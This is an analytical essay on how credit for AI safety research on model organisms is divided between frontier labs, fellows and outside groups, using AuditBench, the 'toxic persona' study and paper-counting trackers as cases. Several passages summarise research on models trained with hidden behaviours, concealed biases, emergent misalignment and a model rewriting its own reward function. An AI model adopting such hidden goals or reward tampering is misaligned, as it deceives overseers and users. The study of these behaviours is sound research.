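| Lab job during university leave | Bowman at Anthropic | Presumably the lab's decision | The lab's | Presumably the lab's decision |
| Outside team working in a lab | Apollo's pilot at OpenAI | Agreed with the lab | The lab selects models, records and staff | The lab may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
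| Shared project on a lab-only model | Højmark and colleagues | Presumably shared | The lab holds the essential models | Lab co-authors must presumably agree |
| Shared project with an outside agenda | Apollo's framework for training | Apollo's agenda | Depends on the models used | Lab co-authors must presumably agree |
| Grant from the labs' industry fund | Apollo's monitors | The fund sets the topic | No control from the money itself | Depends on the grant agreement |
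| Lab contribution to a mixed fund | Donnelly and colleagues | At most a say in selection | No control from the money itself | Depends on the funding source |

The second and third places are close, and another pair of projects could easily reverse their order. Outsiders don't necessarily learn less when the lab has more control. Even after OpenAI's restrictions, Apollo's six assessors should see far more of a frontier model's training than the Tübingen team could. They accept the lab's conditions because they have no other way to see that training.

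Money ranks low because it is replaceable. If OpenAI left the Alignment Project, the fund would lose about a fifth of its budget, and another donor could make up the difference. A team working on Qwen could continue with any donor's money. If OpenAI withdrew the o3 snapshots, no donor could replace them. A lab that grants access also decides what evidence outsiders can study, and it keeps that control after publication. Researchers who hope for access to the next model have a reason to stay on good terms with the lab.

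OpenAI makes a similar distinction. It says frontier labs are uniquely placed to do research that depends on frontier models and large amounts of computing, but have no particular advantage in many other kinds of work. The recipient of a grant for these other kinds of work can remain largely independent even if a lab pays for all of it.

Funding can still tie a group to a lab more strongly than model access does in some cases. The Alignment Project normally pays its grantees monthly in arrears, subject to reports on milestones. A lab that funded a small nonprofit's whole payroll on those terms could put a lot of pressure on it without supplying a model. METR's freedom to choose what it investigates suggests that access can also come with fairly loose conditions. To judge a particular paper, a reader would therefore need to know how much of the group's budget came from the lab and whether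 the group could have used a different model.

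## What the record of a single paper shows

Most readers of a paper know nothing about its authors' budgets or dealings with a lab, and have only the title page, perhaps an acknowledgements section, and sometimes a blog post. AuditBench is a good test of how much readers can learn from these, because its authors include lab staff, fellows and university researchers, and its author list has changed since it first came out.

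Each of AuditBench's 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. Asking a model about its behaviour rarely reveals it, so an auditor has to find it in other ways.

Sheshadri and seven colleagues announced the models on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog on March 10, 2026. The preprint from the next day lists four of the eight (Abhay Sheshadri, Aidan Ewart, Kai Fronsdal and Isha Gupta) under the Anthropic Fellows Program and the other four (Samuel Bowman, Sara Price, Samuel Marks and Rowan Wang) under Anthropic. A later version adds three authors. Elias Kempf lists MATS and the University of Freiburg, Simon Schrodi lists those two and the Fellows Program, and Arthur Conmy lists Anthropic.

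The three may have joined for the revision, or they may have been left off the March list. If they joined later, the March list is the better guide to who built the models, which the team had already released by then. The longer list more accurately shows who wrote the current version of the paper.

### Four ways to count it

A counting rule uses these names to assign credit to organisations. Four simple rules use only the title page and the publication venue, and they give different results for AuditBench.

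The first-author rule assigns the whole paper to the first author's organisation. AuditBench's first author, Sheshadri, is a fellow, so the paper is assigned to the Anthropic Fellows Program. The rule is quick to apply and usually credits whoever did most of the work, but it ignores ten of the eleven authors. It also means that whether the paper counts as the lab's work depends entirely on whether the Fellows Program is considered part of Anthropic.

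Under the any-affiliation rule, every organisation on the title page gets credit for one paper. In March, those organisations were Anthropic and its Fellows Program. The later list also includes MATS and Freiburg, so a single paper adds four to the total. The rule is therefore unsuitable for calculating shares, but it is sensible for finding every paper that a lab could have influenced.

The equal-fractions rule divides one paper equally among its authors, and then divides each author's part equally among that author's affiliations. If a paper has *n* authors, someone with *k* affiliations gives each of them 1/(*n* × *k*) of the paper. For the March list the arithmetic is short:

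- Anthropic staff: 4 ÷ 8 = 50%
- Anthropic staff and fellows: (4 + 4) ÷ 8 = 100%

In the later list, four fellows count in full, but Schrodi counts only as a third of a fellow because the programme is one of three affiliations:

- Anthropic staff: 5 ÷ 11 = 45%
- Anthropic staff and fellows: (5 + 4 + ⅓) ÷ 11 = 9.33 ÷ 11 = 85%

MATS and Freiburg split the remaining 15% equally. Each gets half the credit for Kempf and a third of the credit for Schrodi, which comes to 0.83 ÷ 11, or just under 8%.

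The place-of-publication rule credits a paper to whoever runs the site or journal where it appeared. AuditBench appeared on Anthropic's blog, so the rule credits it entirely to Anthropic. The post does read like the company's own work, because the team distinguishes the auditing agent it released from "our internal investigator agent". But the paper is also on a public preprint server, which belongs to neither side. The rule doesn't help with journal articles either. Betley and colleagues published their GPT-4o study in *Nature*, and a reader can't tell from that whether a lab was involved.

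| Counting rule | March list, fellows as outsiders | March list, fellows as lab | Later list, fellows as outsiders | Later list, fellows as lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author | Outside | Anthropic | Outside | Anthropic |
| Any affiliation | Both | Anthropic only | Both | Both |
| Equal fractions | 50% Anthropic | 100% Anthropic | 45% Anthropic | 85% Anthropic |
| Place of publication (the blog) | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |

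AuditBench can count as entirely the work of outsiders or entirely the lab's, depending on the rule. Whether the fellows count as part of the lab matters much more than which author list is used. If each author gets equal credit, counting the fellows as part of the lab instead of as outsiders adds about 40 percentage points to Anthropic's share of the later version and 50 to its share of the March one. Switching between the lists changes the share by 5 points if the fellows count as outsiders and by 15 if they count as part of the lab.

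Anthropic pays its fellows and chooses their mentors, so the 85% figure is a fair rough measure of the share of the team that the company supported. The 45% figure is closer to the share of the work that Anthropic's employees did, but it may well be too high because it is calculated as if everyone on the list did the same amount. If this team divided the labour as fellows and mentors usually do, the fellows did well over half of the work, though the project was still largely Anthropic's.

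### What affiliations leave out

The affiliations don't show who thought of AuditBench, but the reference list helps. Sheshadri and colleagues created it because earlier studies had produced only a handful of models on which to test auditing methods. One of those studies came from Anthropic, and Bowman, Marks and Rowan Wang had all worked on it, which suggests that the idea came from the lab's side.

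However, three of the four fellows had already built two automated testing tools, Petri and Bloom, with some of the same Anthropic staff. People who had spent months writing such tools could easily have noticed the need for more models to test. The idea probably grew out of work the two groups were already doing together, so it may not have come from any one person or group.

Affiliations don't show who paid for the work either. The team ran its auditing agent 16 times on each of the 56 models with each of 13 sets of tools, which comes to 11,648 investigations that someone had to pay for. Anthropic probably paid for most of the project, given its standard terms for fellows, but MATS or a German funder could have supported Kempf and part of Schrodi's time.

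The title page also doesn't show that the project used a lab-only input, the helpful-only version of Claude. For each behaviour, the team had this model act out 3,000 conversations that displayed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, then trained half of the models on the results. The other half each learned their behaviour from 40,000 invented documents written by publicly released Claude models. A later stage of training used the helpful-only Claude again for all 56 models. An outside group with the same plan would have had to ask Anthropic for access to it or find a substitute.

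People also change jobs. The later version of AuditBench lists Conmy under Anthropic, but Conmy's website, which has a list of papers current to June 2, 2026, gives Google DeepMind as the employer from 2023 to the present. MATS's *Arthur Conmy*, a profile for prospective fellows, also places Conmy at Google DeepMind. A personal website can be out of date, and Conmy may have done all the work on AuditBench after moving. But if Conmy did some of it before the move, the printed affiliation is wrong for that part.

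In this case the mistake would affect only the comparison between labs. Moving Conmy to Google DeepMind would lower Anthropic's staff share from 45% to 4 ÷ 11, or 36%, and the combined share of staff and fellows from 85% to 76%. The total for frontier labs would still be 85%.

A move from a fellowship to a staff job would be more of a problem. Suppose two of the fellows had joined Anthropic before the revision and updated their affiliations. Anthropic's share of the author list would have risen to 7 of 11, or 64%, even though the same people had done the same work. Anyone counting such papers should use the earliest version that has the full team, or check when each author moved.

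### Contribution statements

Some papers include a contribution statement, a note on what each author did. One example is *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026), from the three researchers who joined AuditBench's author list. It compared two ways of finding out how one model's behaviour differs from another's without knowing in advance what to look for. In one, a language model reads pairs of answers and describes the differences. The other uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret.

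The researchers tested both methods on two model organisms. One gave risky financial advice, and both methods detected that the advice was harmful. The other assumed that the user was a woman, and neither method detected this because the assumption rarely showed up in the answers.

The paper has six authors, and its title page lists no frontier lab. If credit is divided equally, Freiburg gets 33%, MATS 25% and a Polish institute 8%. The remaining third goes to Conmy and Neel Nanda, who have no affiliation listed, though MATS describes them as members of the same team at Google DeepMind. Counting them under Google DeepMind would raise the frontier labs' share from zero to a third.

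The contribution statement is much more informative than either figure. Nanda "sparked the initial project direction" and Conmy was the main adviser. Schrodi had the idea of comparing the quality of the descriptions the methods produce, and built one of the two methods. Kempf adapted the other, designed the evaluation and ran most of the experiments. Bartosz Cywiński, who lists MATS and the Polish institute as his affiliations, ran some more, and Thomas Brox of Freiburg also advised. According to the acknowledgements, MATS and two German public funders paid for the work.

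Two lab employees supplied the starting point and much of the supervision, while outsiders did nearly all of the daily work and came up with at least one of the main ideas. Crediting the labs with a third of the paper is a reasonable summary of that division, although the equal-fractions rule produces that figure only by luck.

The team may have had good reason to leave out the employer, since researchers who mentor through MATS may regard that work as separate from their jobs, and the team may have wanted to avoid implying that Google DeepMind endorsed the paper. But readers might want to know that two of the authors worked for the company that makes Gemini, because the paper also tests that model. In a further experiment, Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found that the newer one used tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%. The authors'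 employer probably matters little for a finding about tables, but it would have mattered if they had found a safety problem or reported that there was none.

CRediT, the taxonomy of contributor roles, puts contribution statements into a standard form. According to NISO's *Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT)*, it became an official American standard in 2022, and its designers meant it to complement the author list. Because the roles are fixed, readers can compare hundreds of papers without interpreting each team's wording.

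Listing contributors by role would lose some detail. Nanda and Schrodi would both appear under "conceptualization", so readers couldn't tell that one had suggested a direction and the other had thought of a specific comparison. Conmy, Nanda and Brox would all appear under "supervision", and unless the team also marked who led each role, readers couldn't tell that Conmy had done most of the advising.

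Even this coarser version would clarify much about who did what on AuditBench. If Anthropic's staff appeared only under "conceptualization" and "supervision", the paper would be a lab's idea that fellows carried out. If they also appeared under "software" and "investigation", it would look more like an ordinary lab paper with extra help. The roles listed for Kempf, Schrodi and Conmy would show whether they worked on the original models or only on the revision.

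A CRediT statement would not settle whether a fellow belongs to the lab, because it lists people's roles but not their employers. Authors also write these statements about themselves. A fellow who hopes for a job or a reference from a mentor is in a weak position to argue over who had the idea, so such disputes will rarely appear in the published paper.

### Two clearer cases

*How to Train Your Model Organism*, the October 2026 paper that re-tested the food-loving models, is among the field's clearest examples of an outside paper. All three authors work at Northeastern University, so the whole paper is credited to the university under the first-author, any-affiliation and equal-fractions rules. No lab published it, and Coefficient Giving supported the work.

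Wang and colleagues at Northeastern re-tested other people's models and also built their own organisms with biases in medical reasoning. One overdiagnosed rheumatoid arthritis in women, another was biased toward aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third toward low doses for Asian patients. They started from a version of Llama that anyone can download. An auditing agent then tried to find the bias in each of 163 trained models.

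Even so, the project used the labs' products throughout. GPT-5.2 wrote 2,000 training examples for each bias, and a smaller OpenAI model judged the auditor's reports. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, helped write the code and formulate a mathematical proof. The authors disclose all this and say they did not use AI to come up with the idea or the framework.

None of this makes the paper a lab's work. OpenAI and Anthropic sold the team a service, but they didn't choose the question and had no say over the results. The team could also change suppliers. It tested several openly available models as the auditor, comparing them with GPT-5, and chose Google's Gemma because it was cheaper to run.

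GPT-5.2, a commercial model with the usual safeguards, was good enough to write examples for training medical bias. For behaviours as mild as flattery, an outside team could probably have used a commercial model too, instead of the helpful-only Claude that AuditBench used. The team might have struggled with the more sinister behaviours.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) is, by contrast, clearly a lab paper. Its first author is Miles Wang of OpenAI, not Xilin Wang of Northeastern. An early version lists nine authors, all affiliated only with OpenAI, and marks six as core contributors. Sheshadri and colleagues cite the paper with two additional names, so this author list has also grown. Even if both additional authors were outsiders, OpenAI's share would still be 9 of 11, or 82%.

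The experiments also required access to a lab's internal resources. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to know why a model that learns one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in general. They trained a sparse autoencoder on part of the data that OpenAI had used to build GPT-4o, which gave them 2.1 million features. Then they measured which features became more active after the model learned the bad habit, kept the 1,000 with the largest increases, and turned these up and down to see how the model's behavior changed.

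The feature that stood out responds to speech by morally dubious characters, and the team called it the "toxic persona". Turning it up made an ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down suppressed the misbehaviour in misaligned models. OpenAI's customers can train GPT-4o on their own examples, but they can't read or adjust its internal activity, so an outside group could have looked for similar features in an open model but not in GPT-4o. The team also repeated the training on private versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini that hadn't been given the usual safety training.

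### Building on other people's work

Both papers draw heavily on research by others. The OpenAI team set out to explain an effect discovered by outsiders, Betley and colleagues, and tested its models with 44 of their questions. Betley and colleagues had in turn adapted their insecure code from an earlier study led by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic.

*Persona Features* is an OpenAI paper, although it builds on earlier work by Betley and colleagues, as its authors acknowledge in their opening lines. Nearly all scientific papers build on earlier work, so that alone doesn't blur authorship. A more useful test is whether the earlier group had any control over the later work. Betley and colleagues didn't choose OpenAI's experiments, and OpenAI didn't need their permission to publish.

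The Northeastern paper passes the same test. Besides the food-loving models, Wang and colleagues took 80 organisms from a collection called Pando, in which each model follows a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. They retrained all 80 using a different method and found that the originals had lost some of their ability to hold a conversation, and that their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from an ordinary model's. They modelled their auditing procedure on AuditBench's, but they also criticised the reporting in AuditBench and ten other earlier works. A group that depended on Anthropic's goodwill might have hesitated to publish that criticism, but Wang and colleagues had no need to, because a lab can't easily take back a model that people have already downloaded.

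The answer is different for impact than for authorship. OpenAI might never have looked for a toxic persona, or might have looked a year later, if outsiders hadn't found the effect first. Betley and colleagues' work therefore contributed to a paper that every counting rule would credit to a lab, and anyone who measured the value of outside research by adding up outside papers would miss that contribution. Labs also help outsiders. The Northeastern team saved time by using a procedure that Anthropic's staff and fellows had worked out. An estimate of what each side adds should include both contributions, though neither changes who wrote each paper.

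## What counts of many papers show

Working out who made AuditBench required two author lists, a blog post, a reference list and one researcher's personal website. People who count thousands of papers instead choose one rule, let software do most of the sorting and accept some mistakes. Three such counts cover AI safety research. Their makers were mostly interested in topics other than model organisms, but the results show how much a ranking can depend on the counting rule.

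### Safety papers at three conferences

The largest count is a public tracker from 2026. It covers the 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conferences, accepted from 2019 through ICML 2026. Its makers had a language model read each paper's title and abstract, and the model classed 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety.

They then searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for names on a list of safety organisations, programmes and funders. A language model classified each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention, and picked the organisation that seemed to have led each paper.

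MATS led the most papers, with 48, ahead of Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. The labs are far ahead when papers are counted for every organisation affiliated with them, with Google DeepMind on 107, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

The order changes partly because the tracker counts a company as leading a paper only if the company's own staff led it. A paper with one Google DeepMind employee among several university authors counts toward the 107 but not the 42. Google DeepMind's researchers co-wrote about 65 papers that others led.

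The tracker's makers credit fellowships more generously. They count MATS or the Anthropic Fellows Program as a paper's host even if only the acknowledgements mention it. A paper by a MATS fellow whose mentor works at a lab is therefore a MATS paper, whoever thought of the project. The makers also deliberately applied a looser standard to hosts that aren't companies. They credited some papers to Mila because its members had co-authored or mentored them, but didn't credit Anthropic or Google DeepMind for the same kind of help. They acknowledge that counting secondary authors would significantly raise the two companies' share.

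MATS ranks first partly because the counting rule is strict for companies and lax for everyone else, so the counts can't fairly compare the two. There is still a decent case for crediting the host, since fellows usually do most of the work.

The top three are also too close to rank with confidence. The makers estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, because they searched only the first page and the beginning of the acknowledgements. If all the organisations lost papers at the same rate, the order would stay the same. If only Google DeepMind lost papers at that rate, its true total would be about 47, ahead of Mila. The misses are probably uneven, because often the only printed sign of a lab's involvement is a thank-you to a mentor deep in an appendix, which is easy to overlook.

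Some ties to labs don't appear in print. The tracker's method would count Kempf and colleagues' comparison as a MATS paper with no lab affiliation, because the title page leaves out two authors' jobs at Google DeepMind.

#### How much the rule matters across the whole field

The three labs' totals add up to 232, counting a paper twice if two of the labs appear on it. So at most about a tenth of these safety papers list an affiliation with any of the three, or 11% after allowing for the misses. Even if all of those papers were mixed, changing the counting rule would move the outsiders' share by about 11 percentage points. If all 48 MATS papers had a lab mentor who wasn't listed on the title page, that would add another two points.

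The label is therefore less of a problem for safety research at these conferences than a reader of the model-organism papers might expect. Only about 600 of the papers have a confirmed link to any organisation or funder on the list, and most of the rest presumably come from ordinary university groups.

Philanthropic support for safety research at these conferences is more concentrated and comes largely from one grantmaker. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, while the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in 10.

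None of this can safely be applied to model organisms, because the tracker has only five papers in that category. Reassigning one of them changes an organisation's share by 20 percentage points.

The five papers are clearly not the whole literature. Wang and colleagues at Northeastern alone reviewed eleven earlier works. The tracker assigns each safety paper only one of 17 subjects, so a study that builds an organism to test an interpretability tool may well be among the 657 papers on interpretability. It lists another 34 under scheming and deception. The tracker also leaves out workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where a large part of safety research appears. It would include AuditBench only if one of the conferences had accepted it. MATS counts more than 150 papers with its fellows among the authors, over three times the tracker's 48.

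### Papers credited to three companies

In an older count, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) examined which kinds of safety research Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were publishing, so that other funders could avoid duplicating it. They credited a paper to a company if the company had published it on its website or if the first author listed the company as an affiliation. They found papers by searching the three websites by hand and running an automated search of a preprint server for certain words in titles.

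They found 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024 and put each in the category that fitted best. Of these, 31 were about improving human feedback, 19 were about interpretability, and one was about model organisms.

That figure is out of date. It predates Anthropic's fellowship, and although Delaney and colleagues expected the topic to remain unattractive to AI companies in general, Anthropic now pays fellows to work on it. Even at the time, classifying one paper differently would have doubled the total. Delaney and colleagues placed that paper, in which a model tried to rewrite its own reward function, under power-seeking but noted that it overlapped with model organisms.

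Their rule can treat similar papers by fellows differently. Suppose an Anthropic researcher supervises two very similar projects, one with an Anthropic fellow as first author and the other with a MATS fellow. Anthropic puts the first paper on its blog, so the study counts it as Anthropic's. The MATS fellow posts the second only as a preprint, so the study leaves it out. It doesn't count as outside research either, because the study had no column for that.

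In a count of papers by lab, AuditBench would be credited to Anthropic because it is on the company's blog, even though its first author is a fellow. Kempf and colleagues' paper, whose first author lists no lab, would be left out unless Google DeepMind had put it on its website. A paper by an Anthropic fellow that never appeared on the company's site would count as Anthropic's only if the person counting treated "Anthropic Fellows Program" as Anthropic.

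The first-author test also missed some lab research. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on the risks of AI systems interacting with each other, though they knew of relevant work involving DeepMind. Their search had missed it for reasons such as a first author from outside the company, no link on the company's site, or a title without the right keywords. In an online forum discussion of the study, a reader familiar with Google DeepMind's interpretability research reported that the automated list omitted about half of it. One of the study's researchers replied that adding those papers afterwards would treat companies inconsistently.

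That was a reasonable decision, but it makes the comparison depend on what each company calls a paper on its website. The study counted Anthropic's short "Circuits Updates" because Anthropic's site listed them as papers. A company that used the word more strictly would have looked less productive.

### Dividing papers between companies and universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities, using 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. It did not assign each paper to a single organisation.

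Strauss and colleagues used the equal-fractions rule, so OpenAI gets half a paper, and half of the paper's citations, if two of the four authors work there. But they assign an author with several affiliations to a single institution, choosing one of the eleven they track if they can. On the later version of AuditBench, Simon Schrodi lists MATS, Freiburg and the Anthropic Fellows Program. If the fellowship counts as Anthropic, Schrodi counts wholly towards Anthropic's share, which is then 10 of 11 authors, or 91%, compared with 85% when Schrodi's part is split three ways. If the fellowship doesn't count, Anthropic has only its five staff members, or 45%. MATS and Freiburg get no credit either way, because neither is among the eleven.

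The adjustment cut the universities' count from 795 papers to 438, a fall of 45%, and the companies' from 383 to 255, a fall of a third. The companies' share therefore rose from 33% to 37%, even though the adjustment stops them from getting full credit for a single co-author. The most likely reason the universities lost more is that their researchers write more often with people at places outside the sample.

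Those other places account for about two-fifths of the authorship, which the adjusted totals leave out. A paper written entirely by Redwood Research, Northeastern or MATS fellows would not be in the data. The 37% is therefore the companies' share of what eleven large institutions wrote. It isn't an estimate of how much safety research comes from labs, and it is even less useful for model organisms, where nonprofits and fellowships do a lot of the work. The study also has no category for model organisms. Most papers on them would probably fall under alignment, which includes deception and reward hacking.

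The universities wrote more of the safety papers, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for theirs than any of the six universities. ETO, a group that tracks research publications, also found in *Still a drop in the bucket* that the ranking depends on the measure. Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford publish the most AI safety articles, but Carnegie Mellon comes first when only highly cited articles count.

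Citation totals can depend on a few famous papers. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data seemed to lack a paper with 13,000 citations, written entirely at OpenAI. Including it would have raised OpenAI's adjusted citation total for all its generative AI research, which was 17,709, by almost three-quarters.

The next table applies the rules of the three counts to papers from the previous section, whether or not they were in the original samples. The tracker's column is a guess at how its classifier would label each paper.

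| Paper | Tracker, leading organisation | 2024 study | Strauss and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Persona Features* (early version) | OpenAI | OpenAI | 100% OpenAI |
| AuditBench (later version) | Anthropic Fellows Program | Anthropic | 45% or 91% Anthropic |
| *Simple LLM Baselines* | MATS | Not counted | Not in the sample |

All three rules agree on the paper from inside OpenAI. They come apart on the two that mix lab staff with fellows.

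### Whether counting papers is worthwhile

The 2024 study prompted an argument about what such counts are good for. One commenter thought the companies' small total was quite strong evidence that most safety research happens elsewhere, and suspected that outsiders had written more papers on making models forget dangerous knowledge than the companies had on all topics combined. Another agreed that outside research looked competitive with the labs' and thought it had probably produced more safety progress in total, but objected to using a tally to show this, saying that "counting the number of papers isn't going to be a good strategy".

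A more favourable view in the same discussion was that a count could be a step towards measuring the value of each lab's publications. At the time, people usually counted papers and perhaps asked friends for their impressions. On this view, counting was crude because it ignored how good the papers were and sometimes missed valuable work that wasn't a paper.

The objection seems right about value, since AuditBench counts as one paper although its 56 released models may turn out to be more useful than the text. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) has a more basic problem with units. It compares 59 blog posts from OpenAI and 86 from Anthropic with 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and its author considers treating such different things equally to be its biggest fault.

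Finding out how often papers mix lab and outside work requires counting them. Judging papers by quality would also require a rule for dividing credit. If a panel decided that AuditBench was worth ten ordinary papers, it would still have to decide how to split that credit between Anthropic and the fellows.

The blog-post count recommends a different approach, that of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts grade companies on their safety practices. The index has one indicator for a company's technical safety research and another for its support of external research, so a lab can get recognition for helping outsiders without claiming their papers. A fellows' paper could still plausibly go under either indicator. The experts also grade these two indicators together with two others, choosing their own weights, so we can't tell from Anthropic's D+ in that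 area how they rated its support for outsiders.

### What a count of model organisms would need

Anyone counting papers on model organisms would first have to decide which to include, because some are borderline. The food-loving models have a harmless quirk, and Kempf and colleagues used model organisms only as test cases for something else. A sensible rule would include any paper that trains a model to have a chosen fault, and list separately those that only test other people's organisms. The count should allow a paper to have more than one subject, or it will miss those that are also about interpretability or deception.

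Searching titles for "model organism" would miss some of the papers, including "AuditBench" and the GPT-4o study. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, advised someone compiling a list of safety papers to add those in organisations' own repositories, and guessed that this would raise the total from 200 to between 400 and 500. These repositories are ideal for finding papers, but they can't be used to divide the credit because they include anything the organisation contributed to. The tracker's makers have published their data and code, so a new team could start by rereading their 2,328 papers and then add preprints and blog posts, counting each study once.

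The counters would then need to record several facts about each paper and put off the choice between "lab" and "outside":

- where each author worked at the time, and whether any of them were fellows
- whether lab staff supervised the project, including those who appear only in the acknowledgements
- who paid for the people and the computing
- whether the work needed a lab-only input

Readers could use a single table of these facts to apply any counting rule and see how much the outsiders' share changes. Papers with both lab and outside contributors should have their own category. A division into academia and industry would not work, because MATS and Redwood are neither.

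Software could collect most of the printed affiliations, but people would have to check some papers by hand, and sometimes write to the authors, to learn how many mentors and funders the software had missed.

The hand-checked sample can be small. A random sample of 30 papers on model organisms would contain about 12 mixed ones if 40% of all such papers are mixed, but only one or two if 5% are. Chance would very rarely make one case look like the other, so a few weeks of careful reading could probably show whether the counting rule matters a great deal or hardly at all. Estimating the share to within ten percentage points would take about 100 papers. Compiling a complete list to sample from would be harder, but it is necessary because sampling only from Anthropic's blog or only from conferences would largely determine the result.

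## Shared credit and what would have happened anyway

Even if that table covered every paper on model organisms without error, a funder couldn't tell from it what the field would have lost without a particular fellow or programme.

### One paper, several answers

Suppose a lab mentor and a fellow write a paper worth 10 units of usefulness. The lab would have produced something worth 4 without the fellow, and the fellow would have produced something worth 3 without the lab. The fellow's counterfactual contribution is therefore 10 − 4 = 6, and the lab's is 10 − 3 = 7.

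Both figures are correct, but they add up to 13, which is more than the paper is worth. Working separately, the lab and the fellow would have produced 4 + 3 = 7, so they gained 3 by working together. That gain disappears if either of them drops out, so both contributions include it. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives a more everyday example. If a debater wins by two judges' votes to one, the debater and both of those judges are each counterfactually responsible for the victory. The overlap is a problem only if somebody adds the figures up. For example, a donor might read that the lab added 7 and the fellow added 6, and conclude that the field gained 13.

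The Shapley value, which comes from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, avoids this double counting. To calculate it, imagine that the parties join the project one at a time, note how much each adds on joining, and average the results over every possible order. With two parties there are only two orders:

- If the lab comes first, it adds 4, and the fellow then adds 6.
- If the fellow comes first, the fellow adds 3, and the lab then adds 7.

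The lab's Shapley value is (4 + 7) ÷ 2 = 5.5 and the fellow's is (6 + 3) ÷ 2 = 4.5, for a total of 10. Sempere (2020), in *Shapley Values II*, describes the two-party case as a decision about whether to cooperate. Each party starts with what it could produce alone, and cooperating adds a surplus, which here is 3. Splitting the surplus equally gives the same values, 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 for the lab and 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 for the fellow.

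The result changes if there was a runner-up, an applicant who narrowly missed the fellowship and would have produced work worth 8 with the same mentor. If this fellow had never applied, the field would have had 8 instead of 10, so the fellow's own contribution falls from 6 to 2. The fellow's work, the paper's author list and its contribution statement would all be the same as before.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, works through a similar case in which an organisation has a job where somebody could produce 100 units of good, and the applicants would otherwise be idle. With one applicant, the Shapley values are 50 for the organisation and 50 for the applicant. With two applicants, the organisation gets about 67 and each applicant about 17, and with three it gets 75 and each applicant about 8. The applicants who don't get the job receive as much credit as the one who does, which makes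 sense as a measure of scarcity but would be absurd as a record of who did the work. When plenty of people could fill a place well, most of the credit goes to whoever created it, which for a fellowship may mean the mentor, the programme or its funder.

Finally, suppose the lab and the fellow could each have produced the full 10 alone. The field would have lost nothing if only one of them had been absent, so each has a counterfactual contribution of zero, even though the field would have lost all 10 if both had been absent. Sempere's example is Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at roughly the same time. The Shapley value splits the credit equally, so the lab and the fellow get 5 each.

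A zero of this kind may be visible only in hindsight. If the lab and the fellow each have an even chance of getting the result, one working alone has an expected value of 5, and the two working independently have an expected value of 7.5. The second attempt therefore adds 2.5 in expected value when it begins, even if both later succeed. A funder who pays for a second team on a hard problem hasn't necessarily made a mistake just because the first team also succeeded.

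| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 7 for the lab, 6 for the fellow | What the field would have lost without that party |
| 3 | What the two gained by working together instead of separately |
| 5.5 and 4.5 | Each party's share, if the shares must add up to 10 |
| 2 | What the field would have lost if the runner-up had taken the fellow's place and the fellow had produced nothing elsewhere |
| 0 for each | What the field would have lost without one of two parties who could each have done everything |

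### Shares of the credit and decisions

People who evaluate several organisations at once have good reason to want shares of credit that add up to the total. Sempere (2019) gives an example with two donors, Alice and Bob, who have $1,000 each. Together they could fund a $2,000 project worth 15, or each could fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10. If they consider only their counterfactual contributions, both prefer the joint project, because it needs both donations, so each can claim the whole 15. They then produce 15 in total, when the separate projects would have produced 20. If they use Shapley values, each compares 7.5 with 10 and chooses the separate project.

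According to Sempere, the Shapley value is the only way to divide credit that has a few simple properties. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable parties get equal shares, and a party that never adds anything gets nothing. The order in which the parties arrive also makes no difference, so nobody can claim extra credit by waiting for the others to commit. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the method "indisputably correct" for situations involving cooperation.

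That is too strong. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) had already attacked a simpler form of credit-sharing, in which everyone who takes part gets an equal share. He imagines a hundred miners trapped in a flooding shaft. Four people are ready to stand on a platform, which is enough to raise the lift and save all the miners. You could join them as a fifth or save ten other people elsewhere by yourself. Equal shares would credit you with twenty lives for joining and only ten for going elsewhere. But the four would save the miners without you, so if you join, ten people die needlessly.

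Counting shares can also go wrong in the other direction. In Parfit's second case, the mission needs exactly four people, nobody can replace you, and you could save fifty people elsewhere. Your share of the hundred lives is only twenty-five, so if you counted shares you would save the fifty, and the hundred would die. Parfit would instead compare everything that would follow from each choice and choose the one that benefits people most, however many others helped.

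The fellow with a strong runner-up is in much the same position as the fifth rescuer. If the fellow takes the place and the runner-up does nothing useful, the field gets 10. If the fellow declines and works alone, the runner-up and the mentor produce 8 and the fellow produces 3, for a total of 11. Declining therefore does slightly more good, although a 4.5 share of the joint paper looks better than 3 for working alone. But if the runner-up would do work worth more than 1 without the place, accepting does more good. To decide, the fellow would need to know what the runner-up would do without the place, which authorship records don't include.

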